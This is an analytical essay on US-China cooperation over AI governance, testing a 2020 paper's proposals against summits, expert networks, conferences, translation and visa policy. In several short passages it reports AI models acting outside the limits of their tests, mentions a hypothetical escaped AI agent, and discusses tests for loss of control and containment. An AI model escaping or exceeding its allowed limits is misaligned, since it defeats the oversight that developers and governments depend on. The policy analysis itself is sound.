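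In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues report that the two leaders also agreed to avoid integrating AI into nuclear command and control systems. That goes further than the White House's account of the meeting, which mentioned only human control over the decision. The difference matters because a president could make the final decision while relying on software to determine whether an attack was under way.

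Trump and Xi then held three summits in 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. Shortly before the Washington summit in September, officials held their first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the summit, the two sides agreed to keep talking about AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises, Wu reported for the Associated Press in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

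Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not explain what would count as an incident. Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that threatened national security. Without a shared definition, one government might expect a warning about an escaped AI agent while the other regarded the escape as a company's private problem. Bucknall and colleagues had already suggested that countries work on a common definition.

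The American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue without agreeing on what to call its subject, which is rather close to what Sunstein had in mind. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the Americans wrote "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese wrote "AI Dialogue". Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that a Chinese spokesperson, asked about this, said China "respects their choice of the term", which falls well short of adopting it.

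The United States and China also disagree about where their talks on AI should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and sees its talks with Washington as a supplement, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In November, Trump rejected global regulation and Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

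The Shenzhen summit on 19 November produced a promise about military AI. Describing it in a television interview the next day, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions" (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). These are different rules, because a drone that selects and attacks a single vehicle might break the first but not the second. By late November neither government had explained how the promise would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

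Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over chips and export controls remained after the leaders met. Bessent said that competition would not affect the military agreement, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

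### Shared values or shared interests?

So far, these agreements look much more like Rawls's *modus vivendi* than an overlapping consensus. An accidental war would be a disaster for both governments, and so might an AI incident that one mistook for an attack. Both can want to prevent these even if Confucian and liberal ethics share no common ground. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, described China's relationship with the United States in terms that leave values aside. In Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), he said that respect included accepting each country's choice of social system, and that the leaders had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse of AI.

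Human control over nuclear weapons is the best candidate for an agreement that rests on more than self-interest. Leaders in both countries may well think it wrong to leave such a decision to a machine, and although Trump reversed much of Biden's AI policy, Biden's commitment has been followed by a broader one under Trump. But neither country has had to give up much to follow the rule so far. Rawls's test is whether a party would keep an agreement after the balance of power moved in its favour, and neither government has yet faced that choice.

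The record therefore supports the paper's practical claim better than its philosophical one. Rivals can agree on some rules without sharing values. The authors suggested starting with threats to safety and security, which people in every culture want to avoid, and this was a good guess about where agreement would be easiest. However, the governments have not shown that they reached these rules from different moral traditions, which the authors thought would make the rules robust.

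Agreements based on interests can last for decades, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty has, but inspectors check compliance with that treaty. Neither the US nor China has said how it would check that a human took part in the other's military decisions. Inspectors can count missiles or measure uranium much more easily than they can establish whether an officer considered a target or just approved the software's recommendation.

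## Can academics change what states do, and what became of the recommendations?

Agreements on AI depend on governments and companies, which academics do not control. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues expected this objection and conceded that powerful states and companies have "little incentive to cooperate". They answered that networks of experts had influenced governments before, on nuclear weapons and the ozone layer, and could do so again. They took the idea from the political scientist Peter Haas, who called such networks epistemic communities.

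### How experts influence governments

In *Introduction*, which opened a special issue of *International Organization*, Haas (1992) defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field that matters to policy. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. Economists as a profession share methods but not aims, so they don't qualify, though a group of Keynesians working on particular policies might. A lobby has an aim but no agreed account of causes. Haas thought an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate if its causal beliefs turned out to be wrong, while a lobby would carry on.

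Their influence develops in three stages:

1. Uncertainty. Leaders face a problem they don't understand, often after a shock, and can't tell which policy would serve their country or themselves.
2. Interpretation. Experts explain the causes and predict what each policy would do. This can rule out some options and change what leaders think their interests are.
3. Institutionalisation. Some of the experts take posts in ministries and international bodies, where their ideas can outlast the crisis.

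Academics' ideas cross borders through conferences, journals, joint research and informal contact, and leaders in one country may then persuade leaders in another. The paper's recommendations would strengthen these channels.

Haas also described how the process fails. Leaders may consult experts to justify a decision they have already made, and blame them if it goes wrong. When the evidence is ambiguous and the experts are divided, politics tends to settle the matter. John Ikenberry, a contributor to the special issue, found that agreement among experts had shaped policy only in areas "removed from the political whirl".

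### The two precedents

In the 1970s chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The ozone layer is invisible and miles overhead, so governments needed atmospheric scientists to tell them how serious the danger was. Experts could also help leaders see who would gain or lose from a ban. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production. It also helped that few companies made the gases, substitutes were on the way, and the protocol restricted trade with countries that did not join.

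The arms control case fits the paper's argument less well than the paper suggests. The paper describes a community of experts who gave the United States and Russia a shared understanding of the nuclear problem. But the study it cites, Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), found that the community began as a national one. American experts worked out the theory of arms control, which held that defences against ballistic missiles could make war more likely, since a country that could stop most missiles might risk striking first. Their government adopted the theory as its basis for negotiating, and the ideas then spread to the Soviet Union and into the 1972 treaty limiting such defences.

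These experts had unusual access to power. Jerome Wiesner, whom Adler quotes, ran the staff of a US government study of nuclear defence and later sat on the President's Science Advisory Committee. The study convinced him, before any exchange with Soviet colleagues, that no defence could really protect Americans in a global nuclear war, and this led him to work on disarmament.

If AI follows the same path, academics will first have to persuade their own governments. Contact between academics in Cambridge and Beijing would help spread an idea that one government had already adopted, but might do little to persuade the first government to adopt it. The treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

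Two successes also can't show how often experts succeed. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) found that the concept had developed little since 1992 and that most research focused narrowly on groups of scientists. Haas himself noted that earlier studies had found scientists had, at best, a slight and passing influence on American policy.

### Do the same conditions hold for AI?

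Governments face uncertainty about AI, and in 2026 they had several shocks. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that concern rose in Washington and Beijing after Anthropic released its Mythos model in April, because the model could carry out cyberattacks. In the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026), Dylan Welch listed cases that summer in which AI models had acted outside the limits of their tests. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and Moonshot in China, so neither country could treat the problem as only the other's.

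Experts agree less consistently. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covered a Brookings Institution event in October where James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, rejected arms control as a framework for AI at this stage. He said the two countries see the risks differently and lack the necessary data. He thought standards and guidelines were a more realistic subject.

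Experts are also limited in what they can know. Haas was writing about uncertainty over physical and social processes, and explicitly excluded guesses about other people's intentions. Researchers from both countries could tell their governments how likely a model is to escape from a test, but not whether the other country was secretly training a more dangerous one, which is what matters in a commitment problem.

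AI is also central to the political turmoil. Welch quotes a post in which Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues largely left power out of their analysis, but acknowledged that power relations and political tension probably also posed significant barriers. They hoped that later research would clarify "the limits of academic initiatives". Without that research, they had little basis for saying that these barriers did not undermine their proposals.

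### Google, the United Nations and Brussels

One of the paper's AI examples is Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone footage. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's involvement, and some resigned. Over 1,000 scholars and researchers signed an open letter supporting the employees. Google announced that it would not renew the contract or bid for a $10 billion cloud computing contract with the Pentagon. It also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

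The victory didn't last. Other contractors continued the work on Maven, and in 2022 Google won a share of the cloud contract's successor. In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons from its principles. Two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, defended the change by citing global competition for leadership in AI and arguing that democracies should lead. The race framing that the paper hoped to weaken therefore helped justify undoing one of its main successes.

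Google's employees also had power that most academics lack, because the company needed them and they could leave. In Haas's terms, they were closer to a social movement than to an epistemic community.

The paper credits campaigners with a leading role in getting autonomous weapons discussed under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The campaigners had much more effect on what governments discussed than on what governments were willing to give up. The discussions began in 2014, and in 2019 the convention's members endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles. In 2023 they gave a group of government experts until the end of 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement. The convention works by consensus, so a single military power can block a rule that nearly everyone else supports. In December 2024, 166 countries voted in the General Assembly for further talks and three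 voted against, but the Assembly can't impose a ban.

The European Union is a better example. A group of 52 experts strongly influenced the European Commission's 2020 white paper on AI, and the EU adopted a binding AI Act in 2024. The authors were right to expect that principles from such groups would influence law. However, the Commission had appointed the group and already wanted to regulate, and the experts were European. The authors infer wider influence from the similarity between principles written in different regions, but people who face the same problems may write similar principles without consulting each other.

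### Joint research

The first recommendation was for researchers to work together across cultures on questions that require it. They could compare what people in each region hope for and fear from AI, test claims about differences in values, or design ways to share research and data on safety. They could also study AI's effects on developing countries with experts who live there.

The authors followed some of their own advice. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *The 3rd Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance workshop* (2022) describes a meeting chaired by Zeng and ÓhÉigeartaigh, part of a series that began in 2019. The speakers were a more global group than at the first workshop, and included people from Brazil, Russia, Malaysia, South Africa and New Zealand. None of the eight invited speakers worked for a Chinese institution, although Zeng was a chair and one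 speaker came from UNESCO's Beijing office. The panel discussed which values countries share and which uses of AI are risky, and the organisers put the recordings online.

Some of these people had worked on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics before the 2022 workshop. Eugenio Garcia had been Brazil's expert in the 2021 negotiations, Ang Tee Wee had helped to prepare the text at UNESCO, and Zeng had served on UNESCO's expert group. All 193 member states adopted the recommendation, which isn't binding, but the United States was not a member at the time. People in the network therefore had access to an international institution, but the workshop can't have given them that access.

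The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023, are closer to what Haas had in mind. They bring together leading computer scientists, including Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China, who share a view of the danger and a policy aim. In Beijing in March 2024 the participants proposed "red lines" for AI, including that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval. The red lines are specific enough for a government to adopt, but the scientists who signed them had no power to make anyone follow them.

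Joint research in AI had grown quickly before the paper appeared. Stanford University's 2023 *AI Index* found that the number of American and Chinese collaborations on AI publications had roughly quadrupled since 2010, far more than for any other pair of countries. But the number rose only 2.1% between 2020 and 2021, the slowest growth in that period. The count covers every kind of AI research, so it is a poor guide to work on ethics. It does suggest that scientists kept working together despite mistrust between their governments, and that their collaboration did not prevent that mistrust from growing.

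### Translation

The paper cites several translation efforts already under way in 2020. Jeffrey Ding was translating Chinese documents into English for his ChinAI newsletter, New America was publishing translations of official texts, and Brian Tse had translated OpenAI's charter into Chinese. The main shortage was of translations into English, since Chinese researchers usually read English and few Western researchers read Chinese. For example, a 2017 book on AI strategy from the technology company Tencent had received little coverage in English despite its long discussion of ethics and governance.

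Translation has probably advanced more than the other recommendations. New America's DigiChina project moved to Stanford, and CSET built a large collection of translated policy documents. Tse founded Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that has published English reports on Chinese AI safety work since 2023. American officials can now read in English what Chinese scientists think about catastrophic risk.

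With machine translation, a reader can now get a usable English version of a Chinese regulation in seconds, and can ask an AI model to list other readings of an unclear phrase. That would have helped with the disputed goal in the 2017 plan. But a translation alone doesn't show whether a document is a binding rule, a ministry's draft or a professor's proposal, and foreign readers can easily mistake one for another. Specialists such as Ding are still useful for choosing what to translate and explaining who wrote it.

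Access can be a harder problem than language, because translation doesn't help researchers who can't get the text. In 2023 CNKI, China's main academic database, cut off many foreign institutions from some of its collections, including dissertations and conference papers.

### Conferences

The authors wanted leading conferences to move between continents, so that the same researchers would not always have to pay for long journeys or apply for visas that are hard to get. They praised plans for two major machine learning conferences, ICLR in Ethiopia in 2020 and ICML in Seoul in 2021. The pandemic forced both online, and ICLR's online meeting had finished two weeks before the paper came out.

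Several conferences did change locations once travel resumed. AIES, which the paper had criticised for always meeting in the United States, was held abroad the first time it met in person again.

| Conference | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | Online | Kigali | Vienna | Singapore |
| ICML | Baltimore | Honolulu | Vienna | Vancouver |
| NeurIPS | New Orleans | New Orleans | Vancouver | San Diego and Mexico City |
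| AIES | Oxford | Montreal | San José | Madrid |
| FAccT | Seoul | Chicago | Rio de Janeiro | Athens |

In 2026 ICLR met in Rio de Janeiro and ICML finally met in Seoul. NeurIPS added its Mexico City site partly because some researchers had struggled to get visas, the problem the paper had raised. The organisers had their own reasons to move, so the moves can't be credited to the paper. None of the five conferences met in mainland China in these years, which limits how much the moves helped the relationship the authors cared about most.

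Organisers who move a conference abroad must still follow their own country's laws. In May 2019 the IEEE, an American engineering society, barred employees of the Chinese company Huawei from reviewing papers because of US trade restrictions. It reversed the decision within days, after Chinese researchers protested and American officials clarified the rules. The paper discusses visas but not sanctions, which can exclude a researcher wherever a conference meets.

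### Exchanges and visas

The fourth recommendation was exchange programmes for doctoral students and postdocs. General ones already existed, such as the Schwarzman Scholars programme in Beijing, but the authors knew of only one that focused on AI ethics and governance, a fellowship at the Berggruen Institute's China Center. They also wanted governments to make visas quicker and simpler for AI researchers, including those who work on ethics.

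American policy soon moved the other way. On 29 May 2020, two weeks after the paper appeared, President Trump barred entry to many Chinese graduate students and researchers whose institutions had links to China's military. In July he ended the Fulbright exchange programme with mainland China and Hong Kong. Biden kept the entry ban.

Policy in 2025 was less consistent. In May the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced that the United States would "aggressively revoke" the visas of some Chinese students, but in August Trump said that it would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. The following month he imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for H-1B visas, which American universities use to hire some foreign researchers. In October China introduced a visa for young scientists and engineers that doesn't require a local employer.

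The paper argued that academics are well placed to build trust because they can speak more openly than officials and can work together even if they dislike each other's governments. That may be true once they meet, but a government can keep a young researcher from attending if it sees them as a security risk.

### Did unofficial talks reach officials?

Much of the contact since 2020 has been Track II dialogue, in which academics, former officials and other private citizens discuss matters that governments also negotiate. Two Americans, Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, drew on seven years in one such dialogue on AI and national security in *From Geneva* (2026). They stressed the value of talking steadily even when the two countries compete, and discussed shared worries about AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological threats. We can infer little from the dialogue's length about what either government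 learned from it.

The order of events gives some evidence on whether researchers influence states. At the Brookings event in October 2026, Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested that the governments start by sharing limited information about incidents. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposed technical exchanges on how to test for loss of control and contain models. In November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the planned official dialogue was to cover testing methods and a direct channel for alerts.

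The overlap is close, but the governments had already agreed on the channel in September, so the October advice can't explain it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that American officials announced the plan before Trump and Xi met. Experts had, however, been suggesting ways to report incidents before October. Their advice on testing did come first, but officials may have reached the same idea independently after a summer of failed tests.

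Haas proposed a better check: comparing policymakers' beliefs over time, and comparing countries where experts were active with countries where they weren't. The American record allows a rough version of the first comparison. Hass and Edelman's dialogue continued under Trump, Biden and Trump again, while official policy changed sharply with the president. Experts did not determine which government would want their ideas, though they may have kept those ideas ready for one that did.

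Britain is a more promising place to look for influence, because British officials listened to Whittlestone before the 2023 AI summit and she knew Chinese researchers. Haas thought this kind of access was necessary. Showing influence would require evidence that her advice, or that of someone like her, affected the decision to invite China.

Officials may also want dialogue for reasons that have little to do with trust. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, said in July 2026 that talks let US officials see where Chinese AI is going. According to Chow, she asked whether Americans wanted to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Chinese scientists who read such remarks might reasonably share less at future workshops.

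Chinese participants also need their own government's permission. Chan told the Brookings audience, according to China Daily, that official talks matter because they give a "green light from the top" in China. If he is right, the paper has part of the sequence backwards, because Chinese academics may be able to speak freely with Americans only after their leaders approve.
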